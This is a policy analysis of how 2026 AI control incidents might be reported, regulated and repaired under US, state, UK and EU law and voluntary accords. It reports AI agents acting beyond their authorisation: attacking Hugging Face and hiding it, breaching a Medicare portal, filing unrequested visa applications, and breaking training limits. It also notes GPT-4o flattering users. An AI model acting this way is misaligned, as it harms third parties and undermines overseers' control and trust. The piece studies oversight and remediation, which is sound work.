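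In the 2026 cases, Anthropic would have qualified for protection under the 10-day rule if it had told the government about the false homicide tip when it told the Philadelphia police, nine days after finding it. OpenAI would not have qualified, because it had the Medicare breach on record for at least 29 days before it emailed Services Australia. The words "should have" in the rule also give developers a reason to look for failures. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip, and if a regulator decided that a competent developer would have found it in August, the protection would have expired before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip.

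The requirement that the violation be inadvertent would exclude almost nothing, because control incidents are by definition uninstructed, so nearly all of them are inadvertent on the company's part. The requirement would become useful only when a failure recurs, because the developer can no longer call it a surprise once it is on a list with the developer's name beside it.

### Washington's message, from October to December

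The US government began with a threat. On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic told it about the visa applications, the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force issued a statement, which Curi and colleagues published in full, calling notification and remediation "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation". They expected every AI company to report incidents immediately, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, repair any damage and add safeguards against a recurrence. Anthropic was also to provide "remediation services" to the organisations affected and to any Americans harmed.

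This covers both halves of remediation, but the Force's leaders named no deadline or penalty and cited no statute. They did mention the voluntary memorandum that the leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September.

They also asked companies to tell the public and cooperate with the police. This is close to the opposite of what a pilot does, which is to send a confidential report to an agency that cannot punish anyone. One of the Force's co-chairs, Andrew Ferguson, runs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can sue companies over unsafe products, and a company lawyer would notice that he was reading the reports.

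The administration generally relied on threats at the time. On 14 October, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described it as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety.

The Force adopted its charter the next day, Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, this started the Force's 120-day clock, which therefore runs out on 12 February 2027. Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence and one of the Force's leaders, took on building a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

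On 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). In the one practice on recovery, a developer verifies and strengthens its containment before letting agents run again. Three more practices cover reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The agencies also want companies to set up channels for receiving incident reports from outsiders, and to decide in advance how they will score the severity of incidents and near-misses.

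Including near-misses is the most useful feature here because it lets a regulator learn of a failure before it hurts anyone. But the agencies left a common severity score for future work, so for now each company grades its own incidents, and two companies could score the same event very differently.

At the Force's November 12 meeting, Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Members also discussed how operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, could disclose attacks and vulnerabilities "without fear of legal consequences".

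Bloomberg reported that officials at the meeting went further, advising agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, possibly longer. According to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News's account of the Bloomberg report, an unnamed official said existing standards for regulatory action might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing important information. Bloomberg described this as a shift from threatening AI companies with penalties to offering them incentives.

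It is unclear whether the advice protects AI developers. According to Bloomberg, it encourages AI companies to report serious incidents. But Uren (2026), in *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks*, quotes the Force's statement of 13 November and describes leniency for organisations hit by AI-powered attacks. CNA's account, which also draws on an official statement, mentions fear of legal consequences only in connection with critical infrastructure. The quoted phrases refer to "cyber incidents" in general, so an AI developer might claim the benefit too, but the reading that the leniency is for victims has better support.

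The difference is large in practice. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital through a security hole that the hospital should have closed. Under the victims' reading, a regulator would go easy on the hospital for the hole, but the developer would get no leniency. That would still help a known-failure list, because victims are a second source of reports, which the developer does not control. CNA notes that some of the summer's breakouts came to light only after independent researchers found them. But victims would miss cases like the Philadelphia tip.

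Under the developers' reading, agencies would be lenient toward the companies whose models did the damage. The advice offers weak protection under either reading, because the Force only advises agencies and has no authority over the courts. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue.

Uren thinks the leniency makes sense in the short term, since it would be perverse to punish an organisation for security that was adequate a year ago. But he objects that it excuses victims without pushing them to adapt, and he would like agencies to give organisations more room to experiment with defensive AI. Similarly, a year without penalties for developers is worth granting only if the government gets something in return, and nobody has said what a company would have to repair.

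By mid-November, five weeks after the "not optional" statement, the administration had still not announced a mandatory reporting requirement, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

In December the administration turned to audits and internal controls. On 3 December, officials met six companies that had signed the September accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines the White House announced. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they committed to minimum standards for their internal controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. The list has no deadline for reporting or repairing an incident.

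The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share technical information about cyber threats, was also close to lapsing. In September, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warned companies that the act's protections for voluntarily sharing software vulnerabilities would expire on the 30th. Congress then extended the law to 11 December in a stopgap funding bill, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Defense*. The act was written to cover the signatures of attacks and the flaws they exploit. It works quite well for a report that an agent exploited a particular flaw in a web server, but much less well for a report that a model tends to ignore instructions.

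### Reporting duties in California and New York

Two states have passed laws that make reporting mandatory for frontier developers. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators rewrote to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident": mainly death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Closely follows California's |
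| Time limit | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services; a public-safety authority in urgent cases | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests; the state publishes anonymised summaries | Appears to follow California's |
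| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Must the developer repair the failure? | No | No |

New York gives developers a fifth of the time California does to report an incident, but which incidents they must report matters more. Nobody died or was injured because of the visa applications, the Philadelphia tip or the Medicare breach, and none of them came near a catastrophe, which SB 53 defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A developer could therefore have left all three unreported without breaking either law.

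The Hugging Face attack is a closer call. Investigators found that nearly 700 OpenAI agents took part and tried to hide what they had done, according to IBTimes UK. That could count as a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls. The deception has to happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and OpenAI was testing hacking skills, not deception. But the state would also have to show that the behaviour materially raised the risk of catastrophe, which OpenAI could dispute at length.

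The EU's reporting duty has a similar gap because it also applies mainly to serious harm. So the mandatory reporting laws mostly don't cover the failures that a regulator could still repair cheaply, and the federal guidance that includes near-misses is voluntary.

A developer could file a report, keep selling the model unchanged, and still comply fully with either state law. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that had promised in its framework to repair reported failures might therefore be fined if it didn't, but the developer would have chosen both the promise and the timetable.

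Congress may override parts of these laws. Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would require the largest developers to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce, and it would displace some state rules on incident reporting. Outside evaluators would also have to tell the department within 72 hours about any imminent risk that the bill lists. That is a good idea because an evaluator could still report a risk when the developer had a legal reason to stay quiet.

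### What a report reveals

A useful report covers what the model did, when the developer found out and what it did next. Engineers need those facts to prevent a recurrence. Prosecutors and injured people's lawyers want them too, because a company that knew about a danger and carried on faces much more serious legal consequences than one that did not know. For example, a regulator can use OpenAI's internal record of the Medicare breach to tell whether detection or notification was slow, and anyone who wants to sue can use it to show when the company knew.

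Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by some senators to impose civil and criminal liability on companies that make or use advanced AI. The senators argue that liability would give those companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Supporters of protection from punishment reply that it would also discourage companies from reporting them.

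Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured either one among AI developers. The 2026 record gives some support to the senators. The long delays in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases came before the October statement, when no federal official had threatened to punish late reports, so fear of that threat cannot explain them. Companies could still have feared lawsuits, hacking charges or bad publicity. Bad publicity may worry developers most, and no regulator can grant immunity from it.

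Protection also weakens prevention, because a company that can avoid a penalty by reporting an incident has less reason to spend money on preventing it. The FAA limits this by refusing leniency to anyone with a recent violation. Under a similar rule, frontier developers would quickly lose protection, since Anthropic alone disclosed four attacks on real organisations in one summer. Applying the rule to each failure separately, instead of to the whole company, would be fairer and would keep companies reporting.

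US law already protects some kinds of candour while still letting courts assign blame. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an injured person generally cannot use a repair made after an accident as proof that the company was negligent. The rule is meant to keep companies from delaying repairs for fear of seeming to admit fault. Congress has also barred people who sue over a plane crash from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions as evidence, but they can still prove the underlying facts in other ways.

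An AI law could draw the same line. A court would not admit the incident report itself, but a plaintiff could still use the logs, the emails and the engineers' testimony. If somebody sued, the developer would be no worse off for having reported. But a victim has to know there is a reason to sue, so the protection should apply only if the developer tells the victim as well as the government.

### Protection that lasts only if the repair does

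The FAA also has a programme for companies, which AI regulators could copy more directly than the one for pilots. An airline that discovers it has broken a rule can avoid a fine by telling the FAA before the FAA finds out. It must stop the violation immediately and propose what the FAA calls a comprehensive fix, with a schedule the agency accepts and a later check that the fix worked. If the airline does not carry out the fix, the FAA can reopen the case and seek the penalty.

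This covers nearly the whole repair cycle, and the company takes part voluntarily. The developer knows what fine to expect, and the regulator gets an agreed repair date without first having to prove anything in court.

The programme can fail badly if nobody checks. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had flown 46 aircraft on about 60,000 flights without compulsory inspections for cracks. The airline should have grounded the planes until it had inspected them, but it flew them on another 1,451 flights over nine days, and an FAA supervisor who was friendly with the company knew. Inspections found cracks in six of the planes. Two FAA inspectors exposed the arrangement, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million.

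An AI developer could take advantage of a friendly regulator in the same way, and more easily, because outsiders cannot see whether it has restricted its internal use of a model. A second official or an outside tester would have to confirm the restriction.

Congress tried another combination in 2022 for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Operators must report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours, and in return nobody can use the report as evidence against them. If an operator stays silent, CISA can subpoena the information and pass it to prosecutors and regulators. Operators therefore risk more by staying silent than by reporting, an incentive that the Force's November advice lacks. The rules implementing the law missed their October 2025 deadline, so little is known about how operators respond.

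A scheme for AI could combine these designs. A developer that reported a new failure within 72 hours of finding it, and told the victims, would owe no fine. To keep that protection, it would have to contain the failure within days and meet the remediation deadline on the list. The protection would not cover failures that the developer had hidden or that recurred after the deadline, and the developer would still pay any compensation owed to victims. A developer that reported late would lose the protection, and one that never reported would face a larger penalty than the failure itself would carry.

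Under this scheme, OpenAI would have had until 15 August to report the Medicare breach, counting from the latest date it could have made its internal record. It would have kept its protection from punishment by telling Services Australia and restricting the agent, and would then have had to correct the agent's behaviour by the deadline.

A developer's lawyers would probably see a weakness in that last step. A company that reports a failure it doesn't know how to fix could lose its protection despite trying, so it might decide that not reporting is safer. A regulator could reduce this risk by treating the two deadlines differently. It could withdraw protection immediately if the developer misses the containment date, which is within the developer's control, but extend the deadline for the deeper repair if the developer keeps the restriction in place and shows what it has done toward the repair.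 The developer would still want to finish, because the restriction would limit its use of the model during each extension.

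## Existing law and company commitments

That scheme needs a regulator that keeps a list of known failures, sets deadlines for repairing them and can judge whether a repair worked. No such regulator exists for AI. Some people oppose creating one, arguing that the law already punishes companies for unfair, deceptive and careless conduct, and that a developer can repair its models faster than officials can write a rule about them.

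President Trump's administration is the most powerful supporter of this view. At the White House on 29 September 2026, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Outside government, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued for years that courts and consumer law can deal with most harms from AI.

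OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September, and Anthropic has drafted its own federal bill, even though both companies would gain from being left unregulated. Their motives may be mixed, since a single federal law could also spare them stricter state laws.

The main argument for relying on existing law is speed. Anthropic cut live internet access for its internal evaluations within 11 days of finding the false homicide tip. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and most of its rules on high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027. Developers might retire every model that had the failures of 2026 before a legislature could write a rule about them.

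General laws avoid this delay because they don't mention any technology. Congress banned unfair and deceptive business practices in 1938, and the ban covers AI agents without amendment. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden and favoured tough enforcement, said in 2023 that there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books".

### What general law can punish

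The FTC enforces the 1938 ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. The FTC could easily bring a deception case against a developer that advertised an agent as unable to act without permission while knowing that it did.

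An injured person can also sue for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes use a formula in which a company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than *P* × *L*, the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Suppose a check on an agent's web forms costs $50,000 a year, and without it there is a 10% chance of a $2 million loss. The expected loss is $200,000, so the company should have paid for the check.

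This gives developers a reason to repair known failures even if no regulator lists them. Once a company has seen its model submit forms without permission, it can no longer claim that the probability of harm, *P*, was tiny, and every month of delay weakens its defence.

Under negligence law, a court awards damages only for harm that has already happened. The Philadelphia police lost a few minutes to a message in a spam folder, which is too small a loss for any lawyer to take the case. Most of the failures recorded in 2026 did little measurable damage, so negligence law gives developers little reason to fix them before a more harmful failure occurs.

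### How a consent order works

The FTC can act earlier than an injured person can. It usually does so through a consent order, which is a settlement with the force of law. The agency investigates, drafts a complaint describing the alleged violations, and negotiates the measures the company will take. The company normally signs without admitting the allegations. After a public comment period, the commissioners vote to make the order final, and it usually lasts 20 years.

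The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban, but if the company then breaks the order, a court can impose a penalty of roughly $53,000 for each violation.

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving users about their privacy, for example by changing its website in December 2009 so that strangers could see lists of friends that users had marked as private. The FTC's order, which became final in August 2012, required Facebook to get users' consent before sharing their information more widely than their settings allowed, and to set up a privacy programme. An outside assessor had to examine the programme within 180 days and then every two years for 20 years.

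The assessments did not work well. The accounting firm PwC reviewed the two years to February 2017 and found Facebook's privacy controls effective, even though Facebook had learned in December 2015 that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The data covered up to 87 million people. The public learned the full story only in 2018, from journalists and a former employee of the consultancy.

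In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue in the previous year, for breaking the FTC's order. It also accepted stricter terms, under which a committee of independent directors would oversee privacy, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg would certify compliance every quarter, and the FTC could approve or remove the assessor. In 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of breaking the new terms as well, partly because the assessor had found gaps in the privacy programme. Meta denied the accusation.

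A consent order can include nearly every step of the repair cycle, and the penalty for ignoring it can be very large. But the penalty in this case came seven years after the order, long enough for several generations of AI models to be released.

The Facebook penalty may also be a poor guide to what an AI developer would face, because courts count violations and Facebook had many millions of users. If Anthropic had been under an order not to submit forms without permission, and a court had counted each of the 20 visa applications once, the maximum penalty would have been about $1.1 million. A court could count differently, but a developer may well face a smaller penalty for a rare and dangerous failure than for a common and trivial one.

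### Rite Aid's cameras

The FTC's 2023 case against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, is closer to an AI failure. From 2012 to 2020 Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed customers, searched them or told them to leave. According to the complaint, false matches were more common in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods, and staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

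The FTC argued that Rite Aid's use of facial recognition was unfair because the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent harm, such as testing the system's accuracy before using it. The FTC did not need to identify a fault in the software. The order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years and told it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. If Rite Aid later used another system that identifies people by their bodies or voices, it would have to test that system regularly and stop using it if the company could not control the risks.

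The FTC's order against Rite Aid is a good model for an AI order because it restricts the product first and allows it back only if there is evidence to support that. But the order came late, since Rite Aid had switched the cameras off more than three years before the FTC acted. The company closed its last stores in 2025, less than two years into the ban.

The FTC could write a similar order for an AI developer. The order could name a behaviour, set separate deadlines for blocking and correcting it, and require an outside assessor to run the test for closure. No law prevents the FTC and a company from agreeing to these terms.

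An order would have to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it required the company to make its data security reasonable without forbidding any particular act. An order that required a developer to keep its agents "under reasonable control" might fail for the same reason.

### The FTC under new management

A consent order also depends on who runs the agency. Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could produce detailed customer reviews from almost no information. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of giving its customers the means to deceive people. A consent order that December barred the company from selling any service that generates reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against the order.

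A year later, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC set aside the order, which was meant to last 20 years. It said that the complaint had not met the law's requirements and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. The FTC's reasoning has some merit, because the original case relied heavily on what customers might do with the tool.

Ferguson has been less lenient with some AI companies. The FTC began investigating them in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. An official told ABC News that the agency is looking into possible unfair or deceptive acts (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic.

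The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic are each more than 50 pages long. They cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and the FTC also plans to question senior executives under oath, according to The News' *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Ferguson had suggested in September that developers should be liable for harm when they give agents a hacking test and the agents hack a real target.

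The request for marketing material may mean that the FTC is considering a deception claim. Unfairness is hard to prove when the injured parties are mostly website owners and government agencies, not the developer's customers. Deception is easier to prove if a company told customers that its models were safe and its own records contradict that. As of early October, the FTC had not said whether it had found a violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

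State officials can bring cases without waiting for the FTC. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October under consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. That case concerns ChatGPT's effects on young people and mental health, which are much more familiar subjects for consumer law than an AI agent operating in another party's server.

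### What prosecutors will credit

On 3 December the Justice Department published guidance for prosecutors on judging how well companies that develop or use AI comply with the law. Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the nine-page memo creates no new legal obligations. The department promised not to become a "general regulator" of AI. The task force behind the memo is supposed to advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to the National Law Review.

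Under the memo, if a company detects misconduct early enough to fix it promptly and report itself, prosecutors can treat that as strong evidence that its compliance programme was working. They will want to know what the company's AI is allowed to do, which tools track the risks and how managers respond to incidents. Telling a model to "follow the law" is not enough by itself. An official quoted by the Department of Justice (2026) added that companies should limit what agents may do, monitor them in real time and welcome independent testing.

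The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells prosecutors to judge a compliance programme both at the time of the offence and at the time of the charging decision. A company under investigation therefore has a reason to finish its repair before that decision. A policy from March 2026 offers further leniency to companies that also disclose and cooperate.

All of this matters only if someone might have committed a crime. According to the memo, unplanned AI behaviour does not by itself create criminal liability, and prosecutors will look for willful participation or willful blindness (deliberately avoiding the truth). A control incident is by definition uninstructed, so a developer faces little risk of prosecution for its first one.

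A developer takes a greater legal risk if it knows its agents broke into other people's systems during a test and runs the same test again, because it would have trouble calling another break-in unplanned. An entry on a known-failure list would help prosecutors prove what the developer knew.

### Ten developers and the UK regulator

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has tried to negotiate repairs. On 8 October 2026 it reported that ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, had made or promised changes to how they handle personal data. Existing law covered all the practices in question, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit*.

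TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026) reports that the ICO found some developers using vague language, such as saying that training data "may incidentally include personal data". Others could not show why they needed the data or whether their safeguards worked. The developers agreed to update their privacy policies and legal assessments, and to provide evidence that their methods worked.

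The ICO got ten companies to make changes through one programme, without first having to win a court case against any of them. The changes were not purely voluntary, because the ICO can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. The programme started with 11 companies, but the ICO paused its talks with xAI to open a formal investigation of its Grok system, according to Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026). That investigation showed the other developers what they could face.

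Most of the agreed repairs are changes to documents and procedures, which a company can finish whenever it chooses. Problems in the training itself are harder to fix. In *ICO secures changes from leading AI developers*, the Information Commissioner's Office acknowledges that current training practices make it technically difficult to comply with the law. It is raising this with the government and monitoring the developers' promises, but its announcement does not separate the changes they have made from those they have only promised.

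The ICO has also asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about their agents' behaviour in recent tests. It says an agent's autonomy is no excuse for poor compliance. Data protection law would help only with failures that involve personal data, so it could cover a breach like the one at the Medicare portal but not an agent that breaks into a server holding no personal data.

### The White House Accord

American companies have made their broadest promise in the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Trump called it "self-policing", and he told reporters it was "morally" binding.

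The companies agreed to four layers of checks. Internal controls monitor the models, partly to keep them from hacking anyone unintentionally. An internal team checks that the controls work and that problems are fixed. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls independently. At the top, a committee of independent directors receives reports from the other three layers and must "ensure any issues identified are remediated", as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

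Suppose the internal team at Anthropic found that Haiku was submitting forms too early. The team would report the failure to the committee, which would ask management for a repair and keep the matter on its agenda until satisfied. This process would be a kind of known-failure list, with the directors acting as the regulator. Engineers could add an entry within hours, and the directors could set a tighter deadline than any official would be willing to.

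But the public would not see the list. The Accord says companies should resolve problems "promptly" but sets no deadline. It does not define what counts as an issue or say what happens if the committee does nothing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord also sets no common testing method. The deadlines the companies accepted in December do not cover repairs either.

Facebook's 2019 settlement also created a board committee. The Accord is only a promise, but the FTC can take Meta to court if the company breaks the settlement.

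Existing law may still make the promise partly enforceable. A company that advertises its board oversight and doesn't provide it could face a deception case. Its shareholders could also sue its directors. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to oversee a critical risk. After the two 737 MAX crashes, a Delaware court let shareholders proceed with a claim that Boeing's directors had failed to monitor aircraft safety, and the case settled for $237.5 million. Directors of an AI company who had read a report of an unrepaired failure and ignored it would be in a similar position. However, insurers paid the Boeing settlement, and the suit began only after both crashes.

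The Accord's signatories say it may make sense to turn these steps into law. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the government may let the industry set up its own self-regulatory organisation. American stockbrokers have one, FINRA, which writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of a federal agency. A similar body for AI could set repair deadlines without waiting for Congress to write each one, but it would need the power to expel members, and expulsion would have to leave a member worse off.

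### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's behaviour after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 is the best available test of company-led repair. No regulator ordered any of the steps in the table. The two Medicare dates come from the Australian record, and the rest come from OpenAI's accounts and reports by Axios, Reuters, the Press Trust of India and the Associated Press.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
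|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 7 August | OpenAI says it has paused internal work on its next model, Astra, that does not meet strengthened controls |
| By 12 August | OpenAI has the Medicare breach in its internal records |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training of its latest models and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
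| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the largest run |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia about the Medicare breach |
| 20 September | An agent in a training run breaks its limits and contacts an outside chatbot; OpenAI stops the run |
| By 25 September | OpenAI says it will pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involves tools |
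| 28 September | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI promised in August to rewrite its safety rules, and in September it promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, as Anthropic had done.

The record supports the argument about speed. OpenAI had paused part of its training within weeks, while the European Commission sent its first formal questions in late August. OpenAI also made some expensive choices. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, while its rivals were releasing new models. A regulator would have needed a strong case to order OpenAI to hold the model back.

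OpenAI did less well at judging when it was ready to restart. It resumed its largest run 39 days after tracing the attack to its own agents, and 23 days later, in September, an agent in training broke its limits again. The second incident may have come from a different run and weakness, and it was far less serious than the earlier attack on another company. Still, OpenAI had itself judged its safeguards good enough, and within a month it was adding more. It then said it would resume the paused work only when it was confident in the additional safeguards, which again left the decision to OpenAI.

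OpenAI's delay in disclosing the Medicare incident is harder to excuse. When OpenAI publicly promised better safety, it knew that one of its agents had entered a government health portal, but the company had not yet told the portal's operators. Pausing a training run protects people from future incidents but does not help those already harmed.

OpenAI seems to have improved by late September, when it disclosed an incident within about five days. It is hard to say how much of this was voluntary. Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI knew its own agents were involved, and by September OpenAI faced a Senate inquiry as well as the FTC's. Supporters of existing law can fairly cite the FTC's pressure as evidence for their side, but critics can reply that a less famous failure would have brought much less pressure.

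### What happened after 480 incidents

OpenAI is one company under unusual scrutiny. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) looked for a wider pattern in the AI Incident Database, the public collection of reports about harm from AI. The study selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 out of 1,365 records, leaving out scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and copyright disputes. Software then searched the reports for keywords suggesting that a company had met particular provisions of the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law, or NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

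Of the 480 incidents, 57.5% showed signs that someone had recalled, suspended or removed the system. This share is surprisingly high, given that most of these companies had no regulator ordering them to act. But the withdrawals usually came after harm had occurred and under outside pressure. The companies' own monitoring had found only 24 of the incidents, while journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits had brought the other 456 to light.

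Reporting looked much worse, with no evidence of a report in 82.9% of the cases to which Mumtaz and colleagues applied the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents.

That does not mean 82.9% of the companies broke the law. Companies report serious incidents to regulators, but the database consists mainly of press coverage, so the study would probably have recorded no evidence of even a perfect report if it was filed in confidence. Most of the incidents also could not have breached this part of the AI Act, because it had not taken effect, and many happened outside Europe. Mumtaz and colleagues accept that missing documents can reflect either a real failure or a limit on what the public can see.

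A keyword search also makes mistakes. It may wrongly match a news story that says a company "suspended" an employee, or miss a withdrawal described in words the software doesn't recognise. Mumtaz and colleagues say that someone should still check their coding against expert judgement.

Their most striking comparison is that 87.5% of the incidents companies found themselves showed at least partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring duty, against 5.3% of the others. This cannot show that internal monitoring leads to better behaviour, because the coding for that duty counted how an incident came to light as one sign of compliance. A company that found its own failure therefore scored better almost by definition.

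The 57.5% figure is the most useful one for judging company-led repair, but withdrawing a system stops the failure only while the system is off. The study did not track how many withdrawn systems came back, or whether they still had the same fault. Its closest measure of repair was a search for words such as "remediation" and "correction", which it seems to have found in only about 7% of incidents, although the paper presents that figure as a lack of response plans.

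## Can an AI failure be fixed, and shown to be fixed, by a date?

A company that withdraws a faulty AI system usually wants to bring it back, and somebody then has to decide whether the fault is gone. Lists of known failures, corrective orders and audits all depend on that decision, because a repair deadline means little unless someone can tell whether the developer has met it. The decision is usually easy for ordinary software, but the evidence that an AI model has been corrected is never complete. Developers can nearly always stop an AI failure quickly, though correcting the model takes much longer.

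### Flaws in code and failures in models

A software flaw is in a particular place in the code. Suppose a program copies whatever a user types into memory without checking its length. A programmer adds the check, the vendor gives the corrected program a new version number, and anyone who runs that version has the fix.

In practice, software patches sometimes fail. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026), a study of repeated patches to open-source software, describes first patches that left part of the flaw open and others that introduced new bugs. A version number shows that somebody installed a patch, but not that the patch works, as Waymo's school-bus update also demonstrated. But when a software patch fails, another programmer can read the code, find the problem and fix it.

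Nobody can read a language model in this way. Its behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers adjusted in training. No single number makes Claude Haiku 4.5 submit forms too early, and the numbers that contribute to this behaviour also help it write letters and do arithmetic. A model also normally chooses its words partly at random, so it may fail at a task and then do it correctly the next time. A model's failure is therefore a rate, meaning how often the behaviour occurs across some set of situations.

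A model's failure rate can vary enormously with the situations in which it is measured. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access, looking for attacks on real organisations. It found six runs, or roughly one in 23,500. When it later rebuilt the circumstances of one attack in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first covers several models. But any failure rate depends on the choice of situations, so an entry on a known-failure list has to describe the situations it covers. Otherwise the developer and the regulator will be measuring different things.

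Anthropic also searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning behind that attack and found no single root cause, so a regulator would have no corrected line of code to inspect.

### Six remedies

A developer can respond to a failure in several ways, most of which don't change the model itself. The times in the table are rough estimates for a model that runs on the developer's own servers.

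| Remedy | Time to apply | How much of the failure it stops | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Hours | All of it, while the model is off | Every product built on the model |
| Restricted access | Hours to days | All of it, for the users or tools cut off | Legitimate work that needs the same access |
| Return to an earlier version | About a day | Only what the newer version introduced | Improvements made since, including safety repairs |
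| Changed instructions | Hours | Some of it, and less during long tasks | Other behaviour that the new wording affects |
| Added filter | Days, or weeks if the developer has to build it | Most cases that resemble the known ones | Harmless requests that the filter blocks by mistake |
| Retraining | Days to months | Possibly all of it, though this is hard to confirm | Almost any other behaviour |

OpenAI used two of these remedies within days in 2025. On 25 April it finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. It changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. Restoring the previous version worked because it flattered people much less. Returning to an older model would worsen biased reasoning, since Anthropic's newer models show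 less of it than Mythos 5 does.

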